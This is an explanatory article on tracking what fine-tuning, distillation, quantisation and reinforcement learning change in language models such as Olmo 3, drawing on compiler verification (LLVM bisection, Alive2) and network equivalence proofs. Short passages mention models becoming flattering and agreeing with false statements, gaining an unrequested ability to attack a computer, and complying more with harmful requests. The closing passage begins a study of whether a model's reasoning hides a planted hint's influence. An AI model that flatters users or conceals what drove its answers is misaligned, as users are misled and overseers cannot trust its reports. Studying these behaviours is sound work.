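# Monitoring what fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation do to an AI model

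## The stages of an AI pipeline and what each changes in a model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and its developers build it in stages. They train it on trillions of words of general writing, then on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then on tasks whose results a program can check. They often also train it to imitate a stronger model, and somebody usually compresses it before it reaches users so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Each stage changes the model in ways developers intend and in ways they don't, and testing only the finished model rarely reveals which stage caused the unintended changes. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 small models from scratch because dividing training into stages makes it hard to judge the effect of each design choice.

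### Weights, activations, logits and checkpoints

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Olmo 3 7B, an openly documented model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), has about 7 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with each input while the weights stay the same.

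At the end the model computes one score, a logit, for each token that could come next. A standard formula turns the logits z into probabilities p:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Training proceeds in many steps. At each step, the training program computes a loss, a number that falls as the model's output gets closer to the target, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. For example, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT* shows users how to load that model as it stood at step 1,375.

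The simplest way to measure what a stage did to a model is to subtract the weights in the checkpoint before it from those in the checkpoint after it, which gives the weight difference ΔW = W_after − W_before. *Reuse or Relearn?* (Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues, 2026) divides the size of this difference (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the size of the original weights. In one group of layers of the weather model Aurora, this ratio was 0.055 after fine-tuning at the original training resolution and 0.218 after fine-tuning for higher-resolution forecasts. The ratio measures how far the weights moved, but other tests are needed to measure how the forecasts changed.

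### Pretraining

*Olmo 3* describes a model family that Ai2 announced on 20 November 2025. Ai2 released the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights, so researchers can follow one model from the start of training to the end.

Pretraining starts from random weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports using about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In the three-token example above, it is 0.41 if the text continues with the most likely token and 2.41 if it continues with the least likely. Lowering the loss over trillions of tokens teaches the model grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning, all stored in the same set of weights.

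Two shorter stages follow before developers train the model to answer questions. In midtraining, Ai2 used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for later stages. A further 50 billion tokens with many long documents let the 7B model handle more text at once. Midtraining raised its combined mathematics score from 23.5 to 59.8, and the long-document stage then lowered it to 54.4. The 32B model's score fell further in the long-document stage, from 69.7 to 61.4. Ettinger and colleagues had expected this kind of loss. They made two-thirds of the mix for that stage shorter, high-quality text because a trial with more long documents had lowered scores on the other benchmarks further.

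Some changes to the weights involve no training data. Ai2 ran midtraining twice for the 32B model and averaged the two resulting sets of weights. The separate runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, and the averaged model scored 69.7. A log that listed only datasets and training runs would omit the averaged model, which is the one that went on to the next stage.

### Imitating examples and imitating a teacher

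Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with finished answers and usually keeps the loss from pretraining, applied to the answer. This mainly changes how the model responds. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, but after this stage it answers. Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Instruct DPO* lists two sets of examples for the 7B "Instruct" version of Olmo 3, which gives direct replies. One set includes long written-out reasoning and the other does not.

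Most of the answers in the reasoning set came from AI models rather than people. Ai2 generated many of them with two other companies' models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or took them from collections that others had made in the same way. This is distillation, which means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, and here it happens during fine-tuning.

In its textbook form, distillation compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q at every token. The loss is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

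KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the three terms are 0.2355, −0.0811 and −0.0693, which sum to a divergence of 0.0851. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Its value depends on their order, and swapping teacher and student gives 0.0920. To lower the loss, training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to p_i − q_i, the teacher's probability minus the student's, so the first logit rises and the other two fall.

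A developer who has the teacher's text but not its probabilities can train the student on that text with the ordinary next-token loss. Averaged over enough samples, this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so it trains the student towards the same target. This no longer holds if the developer filters the text. Ai2 removed answers that failed correctness checks, repeated themselves too much or mentioned other model developers, so a student trained on the rest learns to match the filtered answers rather than the teacher's full output.

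### Preferences and rewards

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose standard loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) ] )

Here y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. π is the probability of a whole answer under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy from before the stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly that gap counts. The loss can fall even while both answers become less likely, if the rejected one drops further.

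Ettinger and colleagues isolated the effect of the training objective in an experiment on an early 7B reasoning checkpoint with an average score of 70.3. Training it to imitate answers from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, lowered the average to 64.5. When they instead paired those answers with bad ones from a tiny model and ran DPO, the average rose to 72.9. Knowing which texts went into a stage is therefore not enough to predict even whether the score will rise or fall.

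The last training stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and a program scores them by comparing a mathematical result with the reference, running code against tests, or checking whether the answer obeys the prompt's constraints. For open-ended chat, another language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. If one answer in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the good answer's advantage is 0.75 and each of the others' is −0.25. Training then makes the good answer's tokens more likely and the other answers' tokens less likely. The prompts exist beforehand, but the model writes the text it trains on during the run.

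Many reinforcement learning recipes penalise KL divergence from the starting checkpoint to keep the new model close to it. Ettinger and colleagues dropped this penalty to allow larger changes, and report that training stayed stable. They kept a limit on the size of each update, but many small updates in the same direction can add up to a large change.

Their scores for the 7B Instruct model show what the three stages did:

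| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Safety tests | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

Mathematics improved throughout. Recall of facts rose and then fell by 6.6 points, far more than the typical variation of about 0.2 points between repeated runs of that test. The safety figures are less certain, because Ai2's model card gives 89.2, 90.2 and 87.3 for the same three stages. Both sets of figures show a drop of two or three points during reinforcement learning, but the small rise before it could be noise. In the 32B Instruct model the drop came a stage earlier, in preference training, when the score fell from 92.1 to 88.9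 before recovering slightly to 89.5. The stage at which a model loses some of its safety training may therefore depend on its size, even under much the same recipe. Ai2 (2026) reports that, in a separate study, the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of a rise in Olmo's compliance with harmful requests to individual preference examples.

People who adapt a finished model often cannot afford to adjust every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the weight difference:

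W_after = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B at 4,096 by 16 and A at 16 by 4,096, training adjusts only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 per cent as many. Every entry of W can still change, but the changes to its rows must all be combinations of at most 16 independent directions. B and A can be stored in a small separate file, and an inspector who has that file can compute the whole weight difference without subtracting the original weights from the new ones.

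### Rounding the weights

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. In its simplest form, it needs no training data and does not minimise a loss. It takes a group of weights, divides each by a common scale s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores it. To run the model, the program multiplies each stored number by s.

Four bits can represent sixteen values, and a common quantisation scheme uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7. For the weights 0.12, −0.47, 0.81 and 0.05, the scale is the largest weight divided by 7, or about 0.1157.

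| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Weight after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.116 |
| −0.47 | −4.06 | −4 | −0.463 |
| 0.81 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |

The last weight, 0.05, rounds to zero, as would any weight in this group smaller in magnitude than half the scale (about 0.058). This result depends on the other weights in the group. Without the 0.81, the scale would be 0.47/7, and 0.05 would become 0.067.

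Rounding can also undo or exaggerate changes from an earlier stage. If fine-tuning had moved the first weight from 0.12 to 0.14, both values would round to 0.116 and the change would disappear. If it had moved the weight to 0.18, the result would round to 0.231, making the shift nearly twice as large as intended. Researchers disagree about how much this affects a model's behaviour.

People outside Ai2 have quantised Olmo 3. LM Studio Community's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-GGUF*, a download page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers copies of the 7B Instruct model at nominally 4, 6 and 8 bits, with file sizes of 4.47, 5.99 and 7.76 gigabytes. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at the 16 bits per weight that Ai2 used in pretraining. Users can also quantise the model themselves with a setting, given in Ai2's model cards, that converts the weights to 8 bits as the model loads. Unless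 the user saves the converted model, it exists only in the memory of their machine, and there is no file to inspect.

### Unexpected growth

Unexpected growth is an unplanned rise in a behaviour, a capability or an internal feature between two checkpoints. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents something a person can name.

- A company fine-tunes a model on courteous customer-service replies. The share of answers in which the model agrees with a customer's false statement goes from 4 to 19 per cent. This is growth in a behaviour.
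- A developer trains a model to repair faulty programs. Its success rate at breaking into a test computer goes from 10 to 30 per cent, although no training example involved an attack. This is growth in a capability.
- After reinforcement learning, a feature that is active on text about exams and grading becomes three times as strong on ordinary prompts, while every test score stays where it was. This is growth in an internal feature.

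The growth need not be harmful. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their 32B reasoning model from 750 to 2,300 steps, using prompts for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. In summarising the longer run, they credit it with gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following, and describe most other benchmarks as largely unchanged. The safety gain may have been unplanned, depending on what the team expected before the run.

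A specification written before a stage begins would settle that by stating what the stage should change and what it should leave alone. Anyone with access to both checkpoints could expose the agreeable customer-service model by comparing their outputs on the same prompts. No test score changed in the case of the exam feature, so only an inspection of the model's internals (its weights and activations) would catch it. The training inputs (data, rewards and the text a model produces during reinforcement learning) can point to the cause of a change and sometimes give warning of it. A verifiable record of the data, code and earlier checkpoint that produced each saved model lets an outsider confirm that the model under test is the one the developer documented.

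## Checking each stage as compilers check program transformations

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Like an AI pipeline, it works in steps, and compiler developers have good tools for finding which step went wrong. Many of these tools belong to LLVM, an open-source compiler toolkit. LLVM first turns a program into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple language between the programmer's and the processor's. A long series of passes then rewrites the IR. Each pass makes one kind of change, such as removing unused instructions, and outputs a valid program for the next pass.

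LLVM's developers can print the program after every pass, use a handful of runs to find the pass that introduced a fault, and often prove that a change preserved the program's meaning for every possible input. The case for holding AI developers to the same standard rests on these existing abilities, and the need is similar too. *Translation Validation for LLVM’s AArch64 Backend* (Berger, Briles and colleagues, 2025) describes a car manufacturer's software architect who wanted to use the newest version of LLVM. Safety-critical projects usually keep one compiler version for a product's whole life, because their engineers at least know its faults. Companies that build products on a language model face a similar choice about whether to keep the old version or switch whenever its developer releases an update.

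### What a compiler records at each pass

Schmeiser (2020), in *Understanding Changes made by a Pass in the Opt Pipeline*, used a short C program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to N. LLVM ran 207 passes on it, and only 20 changed anything. LLVM's summary statistics showed that the compiler had deleted 22 instructions and one loop, but not at which point in the sequence. Developers could print the IR after every pass, but this produced 7,370 lines, and they had to compare the printouts themselves. Schmeiser presented an option that prints the IR only when a pass has changed it, with a one-line note for each of the other passes. This cut the output to 700 lines.

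AI developers can keep the same kind of record by saving checkpoints. At 14 gigabytes each, 200 checkpoints of a 7B model would fill 2.8 terabytes, and storing them would cost little compared with training.

Compilers also track a program's size, because some passes make programs longer. Inlining, for example, replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. Suppose the first of ten functions calls a small helper twice, and each of the other nine calls the one before it twice. Inlining every call would put 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of the helper into the tenth function. LLVM can report how many IR instructions each pass added or removed, and GHC, the main Haskell compiler, can print the program's size after each pass. GHC also stops with an error if its simplifier makes more rewrites than a limit that rises with the program's size. The limit catches rewriting rules that would otherwise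 trigger each other for ever.

A size report would not catch an unexpected increase in one of a model's behaviours, because fine-tuning can leave the number of weights unchanged, as it does for Olmo 3 7B. The size of the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning varies, but it doesn't show which behaviour changed. To get a warning like GHC's, a developer has to choose a behaviour to measure, such as agreement with false statements, before knowing which behaviour will increase.

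### Finding the faulty pass by bisection

Suppose a program works without optimisation but crashes when LLVM optimises it. LLVM's *Using -opt-bisect-limit to debug optimization errors* explains how to find the optimisation pass responsible. LLVM numbers the passes as it runs them, and the developer sets a limit. In the guide's example the limit is 16, so LLVM runs passes 1 to 16 and skips the rest. The numbering up to the limit stays the same from run to run.

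Each run can then halve the number of suspects. For 200 passes, eight runs are enough, because 2⁷ is only 128 and 2⁸ is 256. If pass 137 is at fault, the search goes like this:

| Run | Limit | Compiled program | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | works | 101–200 |
| 2 | 150 | crashes | 101–150 |
| 3 | 125 | works | 126–150 |
| 4 | 138 | crashes | 126–138 |
| 5 | 132 | works | 133–138 |
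| 6 | 135 | works | 136–138 |
| 7 | 137 | crashes | 136–137 |
| 8 | 136 | works | 137 |

A pass that works on functions gets a new number for each function, so the search can end at one pass on one function. Developers can then use finer counters to find the individual rewrite. LLVM never skips passes that the compiler needs to produce a working program.

The method depends on a program compiled with only the first 100 of 200 passes giving the same results as one compiled with all 200, only more slowly. This should hold for any number of passes, so the same test applies however many are run.

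Saved checkpoints allow a similar search. A developer who finds a bad habit in a finished model can test the checkpoint from halfway through training, then, depending on the result, the one from a quarter or three-quarters of the way through, and so on. This needs no retraining, and 200 checkpoints again take about eight tests. But the test has to make sense for every checkpoint it is used on. A test of polite refusal, for example, is meaningless for a pretrained model that doesn't yet answer questions. The habit also has to persist once it appears. Recall of facts in Olmo 3 7B Instruct rose in one stage and fell in the next, and a halving search on such a score could settle on the wrong point. Random variation in scores can cause the same error, since one misleading result sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Testing every checkpoint takes longer but avoids these errors.

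### Refinement and translation validation

Bisection begins after somebody has noticed a fault, whereas translation validation checks every compiler run. After each run, a separate tool checks that the output program is a correct version of the input program. Nobody has to prove the compiler itself correct, which would be hard for LLVM because its code generators alone, the parts that produce processor instructions, amount to about a million lines of C++.

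The test for correctness is refinement. A new program refines an old one if everything the new program can do is something the old program could have done:

behaviours(new) ⊆ behaviours(old)

Lopes and Regehr illustrate this with two small functions in *Alive2 Part 1*. The old function divides one 16-bit integer, x, by another, y. The new function does the same, except that it returns 8888 when y is zero.

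| Input | Old function | New function |
|---|---|---|
| x = 12, y = 4 | 3 | 3 |
| x = 12, y = 0 | anything at all | 8888 |

Division by zero is undefined behaviour in LLVM, so the old function could have returned any number or crashed. Returning 8888 is one of the permitted outcomes, so the new function refines the old one. The reverse replacement would be an error, because it would replace a function that always returns 8888 with one that might do anything.

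Alive2, the tool that Lopes and Regehr describe, translates the two functions into logic and uses a solver to search for an input on which refinement fails. This avoids trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit integers one at a time. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the change is correct for every pair. If the solver finds one, Alive2 prints it. For the opposite replacement, it printed y = 0.

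Refinement also composes. If program C can do only what B can do, and B can do only what A can do, then C can do only what A can do. So a compiler is correct as a whole if every pass refines its input. This is the strongest reason for checking a pipeline one step at a time.

Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) ran *Alive2* on LLVM's unit tests and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by publication. LLVM had been passing these tests, but Lopes and Regehr explain that most of them check for something superficial. For example, a test of whether LLVM turns a division into a faster shift may look only for a shift instruction in the output, while Alive2 checks whether the result is right for every input. The project also led to eight changes to LLVM's language reference, the document that defines what IR programs mean. So compiler developers did not start with a complete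 specification either, and trying to prove transformations correct helped them improve the one they had.

Berger and colleagues extended the method to the part of LLVM that produces instructions for 64-bit ARM processors, which most phones use. Their tool, arm-tv, translates these instructions back into IR and uses a modified Alive2 to compare the result with the original IR. It exposed 46 previously unknown miscompilations, in which LLVM had produced a wrong program.

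One LLVM bug involved replacing a single byte in a block of 16. LLVM had reduced the operation to one instruction, which wrote the new byte at the block's starting address plus an index. This was right for indexes from 0 to 15, but an index of 20 made the program overwrite memory outside the block. LLVM's rules allow a useless result when the index is too large, but not damage to other memory. The corrected code keeps only the last four bits of the index, so 20 becomes 4 and the write stays inside the block. Ordinary testing could easily have missed the bug, because a tester would have had to use an index that was too large and then trace the damage back to its cause.

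Lopes and colleagues call Alive2 bounded because it limits the work it does and so misses some bugs. In the version that Lopes and Regehr describe, it follows each loop for only one iteration, so it cannot detect a fault that first appears in the second. It examines one function at a time, so it cannot check inlining. The solver runs out of time on some code, often because of floating-point arithmetic. Neural networks consist almost entirely of floating-point arithmetic, so they would be hard for Alive2 to check even if someone had a specification for them.

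### Where learned changes differ

Developers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, so a check for unchanged behaviour would reject every successful fine-tuning stage. Refinement allows some changes, since it requires only that the old model could have produced any output the new one can, but it doesn't help here. If the program that runs the model picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, both models can produce any text, because the formula that turns logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The new model then refines the old one even if it now lies in nearly every answer. If the program always picks the most likely token, each model has only one answer per prompt, so refinement requires the new answers to match the old ones word for word.

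A useful rule would have to specify which answers may change, in what direction and by how much. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) regard the problem of specifying what a neural network should do as at most partially solved. Developers can write partial rules, for example that fine-tuning on customer-service replies must not raise the share of answers that agree with false statements above 5 per cent. Tests on a sample of prompts can check this and are worth running. But such a rule covers only one behaviour that somebody thought of in advance, whereas LLVM's rules cover every input to every program.

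A learned change is also harder to read than a compiler's. A compiler pass that deletes 22 instructions leaves the rest of the program alone. In ordinary fine-tuning, each training step computes how every weight affects the loss and adjusts most of them. Some adjustments are too small for the storage format and are lost to rounding, but many weights can still change over many steps. Even low-rank fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix. No single entry holds an instruction such as "agree with the customer", and researchers disagree about how well anyone can describe a learned change in words.

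Repeating a training stage may not produce the same model. One reason is that computers round the results of floating-point arithmetic, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format can't store the last digit of 100,000,001. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Graphics processors compute parts of a long sum in parallel, and the order in which they combine those parts can vary between runs. Each training step builds on the last, so small differences can grow. Reinforcement learning adds more variation, because the model generates its own training text partly at random.

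These differences can be large enough to hide the effect a developer is looking for. Ai2's two midtraining runs for the 32B Olmo 3 model ended 1.4 points apart in mathematics. If a developer removed a suspect dataset, trained again and saw a change of one point, the dataset might not be the cause. The developer would need several runs with the dataset and several without it to tell. Developers can fix the random choices and the order of additions, but this usually slows training. Quantisation is easier to repeat, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) proposes re-running it to check that nobody has edited the resulting file.

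Leaving out a training stage is harder than leaving out a compiler pass. A compiler developer can run LLVM without a suspect pass, and the remaining passes will work on whatever program reaches them. To find out what a model would be like without preference training, an AI developer has to repeat reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint. The model will then learn from different answers and rewards, so the result shows what the shorter pipeline produces but doesn't isolate what preference training contributed to the original model. Subtracting a stage's low-rank weight difference from the finished model is quick, but any later training took place with that difference present, so the remaining weights may depend on it.

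Compiler passes also affect one another, since one pass often creates opportunities for the next. But if every pass is a refinement, these interactions cannot make the final program wrong. AI developers have no such guarantee. Rounding during quantisation can erase a change from fine-tuning or nearly double it. OpenAI suspected that its GPT-4o update of April 2025 became excessively flattering because it combined several changes that had each looked beneficial.

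### Proving that a compressed network is equivalent

Some of these objections apply much less to compression. A developer who quantises a model, or prunes it by removing some of its parts, wants it to go on behaving as before. The original network can then serve as the specification. Researchers in formal verification use two main definitions of "behaving as before", both for a chosen region X of possible inputs. In ε-equivalence, the outputs of the two networks must stay within a small distance ε of each other:

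‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

In top-1 equivalence, both networks must give their highest score to the same option:

argmax f₁(x) = argmax f₂(x) for every x in X

Neither definition implies the other. Suppose the original network gives two options scores of 2.00 and 1.95, and the compressed one gives them 1.96 and 1.99. Each score has moved by only 0.04, so the two networks pass with ε = 0.05, but the highest-scoring option has changed. If the scores instead go from 2 and 1 to 20 and 1, the highest-scoring option is the same, but its score has moved by 18.

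Top-1 equivalence composes across stages, as refinement does. If each of four compression steps preserves every top-ranked output, so does the whole sequence. Under ε-equivalence, however, errors can add up, so four steps that each pass at 0.05 guarantee only that the final outputs are within 0.20 of the originals.

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021), Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence in 2024. Both results concern networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Once we know which ReLUs are passing their numbers on, the network is a linear function and easy to analyse. But each ReLU can either pass its number on or output zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to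 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

One input on which two networks differ is enough to show that they are not equivalent, and anyone can confirm it by running both. Finding such an input is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. Proving that no such input exists is the corresponding coNP-complete problem. The proof for ε-equivalence starts from the problem of whether any input makes a single network's output meet a given condition, which is already known to be NP-complete. It builds a second network from a copy of the first and an encoding of the condition, so that the two differ by at least ε exactly when such an input exists. A fast method for comparing two networks would therefore also solve the single-network problem quickly.

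No known method solves all such problems without taking exponentially longer as networks grow, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But this applies to the hardest cases, and a network and its rounded copy are much more alike than two arbitrary networks.

Differential verification exploits that likeness. Take one weight from the earlier rounding example, which went from 0.12 to 0.116, and an input x between −1 and 1. A tool that analyses the two networks separately finds that one output lies between −0.12 and 0.12 and the other between −0.116 and 0.116. From those ranges alone, the outputs could be as much as 0.236 apart. A tool that follows the difference directly finds that it is 0.004 times x, so it can't exceed 0.004. For a later layer with weight w in the original and w′ in the copy, the rule is

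δ_out = w · δ_in + (w − w′) · x′

where δ_in is the difference that has built up so far and x′ is the copy's input to that layer. ReLUs make the calculation inexact, so the tool uses a range that is certain to contain the true difference. If this range is too wide to settle the matter, the tool splits the region of inputs in half and tries each half separately.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool of this kind, VeryDiff, and tested it on networks before and after pruning. On ACAS networks, which are small and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it proved ε-equivalence in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the best rival. In another 153 cases, it found that pruning had changed the output by more than the tolerance ε. On networks that read handwritten digits, it completed 352 proofs, about twice as many as the best rival, but each proof covered only small alterations to a particular image.

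Tracking the difference between the two networks did not help prove top-1 equivalence. Teuber and colleagues say that proving it over a large part of the input space is typically impossible, because pruning always changes some answers. They suggest requiring the networks to give the same top answer only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of 0.9 means that the top score exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the scores can shift slightly without changing the answer. VeryDiff proved 77 cases of this weaker property on networks that classify particle collisions, while a leading general-purpose verifier proved 18. For three of the networks, neither tool could prove the property at any confidence threshold below 0.9999999, and a threshold that high excludes almost every input of interest.

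*CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) builds the proof into quantisation. Its program searches for the smallest number of bits for each layer, then uses a verifier to check whether the quantised network always has the same top-ranked output as the original in the chosen input regions. If the verifier finds an exception, the program adds it to a list of inputs on which the next attempt must match the original. The paper reports success on its test networks, which included five ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each.

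All the proofs concern networks that are tiny by the standards of language models. An earlier tool handled a pair of digit-reading networks with 84 ReLUs between them. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, six layers of 50 ReLUs and five outputs, or about 13,000 weights. Olmo 3 7B has more than 500,000 times as many, and its layers multiply activations by one another, which ReLU networks don't do. The size of the largest network checked is still a poor measure of what the tools can do, because a large network over a tiny region of inputs can be easier to check than a small network over a wide one.

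Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly checked for less than full equivalence, on networks for the same kinds of task. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) starts from a proof that the original network has some property, such as never recommending a certain manoeuvre in a certain situation, and reuses parts of that proof to check the property in the compressed copy. This saves time but does not check the copy's other behaviour. Li and Li tested the method on ACAS Xu and digit-reading networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, comparing one network's outputs on two similar inputs. Its 817 test problems came from ACAS Xu and from classifiers of digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

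*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires the outputs to stay within ε on at least a stated share of inputs, rather than on all of them. They point out that a strict test gives the same verdict on a compressed network that deviates on 0.5 per cent of inputs and on one that deviates on 10 per cent. Their tool handles quantisation and pruning, and they tested it on ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The weakness is that their basic definition measures the share by volume, so every part of the input region counts equally. Real users don't spread their requests evenly, and an attacker would look for the inputs that fall outside the guarantee.

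A strict equivalence test would probably fail on a language model because of near-ties between tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and on some of them the two leading tokens will have almost the same logit, say 5.01 and 5.00. A rounding error of 0.02 is enough to change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. A verifier that reported this would be right, but the report would be of little use to a developer deciding whether to release the compressed model. The developer needs to know how often the two versions disagree, on what kinds of prompt, and whether the new answers are any worse.

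## Comparing a model's behaviour before and after a stage

One view of monitoring is that outputs are what matter, because they are all that users of a language model see, so developers should test each checkpoint against the one before it. This doesn't require understanding the weights, and an outsider can compare two released versions through a company's public interface without having the files. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues published after each stage of Olmo 3 are a simple example, but they are averages, which can hide most of what changed.

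### Paired tests and the flip rate

Suppose a developer puts the same 1,000 questions to the checkpoints before and after a fine-tuning stage.

| | Right after the stage | Wrong after the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the stage | 660 | 40 |
| Wrong before the stage | 38 | 262 |

Accuracy falls from 70.0 to 69.8 per cent, which looks like no change at all. But 78 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate, the share of test items on which two versions differ in being right or wrong, is 7.8 per cent. (Rounding the weights also causes flips, so the same measure is useful for quantised models.)

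Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that the two kinds of flip should not cancel out, because remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They count the 40 losses as forgetting and the 38 gains as backward transfer.

They also correct for guessing. If each question has four options and the model guesses when it doesn't know, then for every three wrong guesses there should be one lucky one. The 300 wrong answers before the stage therefore imply about 100 lucky ones. If the later checkpoint guesses afresh, about 30 of those 100 will turn into wrong answers by chance:

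chance forgetting = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after) = 0.1 × 0.302 ≈ 0.030

Here a is accuracy and k is the number of options. The correction leaves about 10 of the 40 losses as real forgetting, and the matching formula for gains leaves about 8 of the 38. The correction assumes that guesses before and after the stage are independent, which is doubtful for two neighbouring checkpoints. A model that always picks its most likely token may well make the same guess twice, in which case the formula subtracts too much.

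### Separating changes from noise

The drop of two questions in this example could easily be due to chance. If the stage had no overall effect, each of the 78 flips would be equally likely to go either way, and the gap between losses and gains would typically be around √78, or 9 questions. A developer who accepts one false alarm in twenty needs a gap of about 17 to conclude that the stage had an effect. McNemar's test uses this reasoning and counts only the flips. If the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions, the developer would need a gap of about 40, because one set might happen to be harder than the other.

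Flips also occur when a developer runs a single checkpoint twice. If the program picks tokens at random and the model gets a certain question right 90 per cent of the time, one run will be right and the other wrong in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases. So a flip rate of 7.8 per cent means little until the developer knows how often answers flip between two runs of the earlier checkpoint. Asking each question many times and comparing the rates of correct answers is more informative, but takes more computation.

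Running many tests at once creates false alarms. With 100 tests and a significance threshold of 5 per cent, about five will show a change even if the stage did nothing. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.05 per cent in this example but makes small real changes easier to miss. A developer can avoid some of that loss by using the first round to find possible changes, then repeating only the tests that flagged one, with new questions.

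If 2,000 sampled answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model handling a million requests a day would fail about 1,500 times a day.

### Tracing a change to its stage

Harmon and colleagues applied their counts to almost 30 pairs of models, each made up of a starting checkpoint and a model trained from it. They used 12 public benchmarks covering close to 100 subject areas.

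| Stage | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or mathematics | low to moderate | low |
| Instruction tuning (learning to follow requests) | low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | moderate, mainly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training from a pretrained model | mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and large in culture | large in mathematics and logic |
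| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | low | low |
| The same with much more data | mixed | mixed |

This forgetting is milder than the older literature on "catastrophic forgetting" suggests, and losses concentrate in culture and knowledge while mathematics improves. However, the results locate the changes only roughly. Harmon and colleagues did not separate imitation of examples from reinforcement learning, because the two gave similar patterns. Some of the apparent forgetting may also reflect difficulty in extracting the model's answers. When asked who was president, a model specialised for code sometimes answered and then went on to write code, which made its answer hard to extract. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

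In a case study on the forum LessWrong, Arav Dhoot compared four public checkpoints of Olmo 3, taken after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. He planted a wrong answer as a hint in a block of metadata attached to each question. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether Olmo gave the planted answer and, if so, whether its written reasoning hid the hint's influence. Dhoot chose 100 questions from those that Olmo answered correctly without a hint in at least two of four attempts, and sampled 20 answers to each at every checkpoint.

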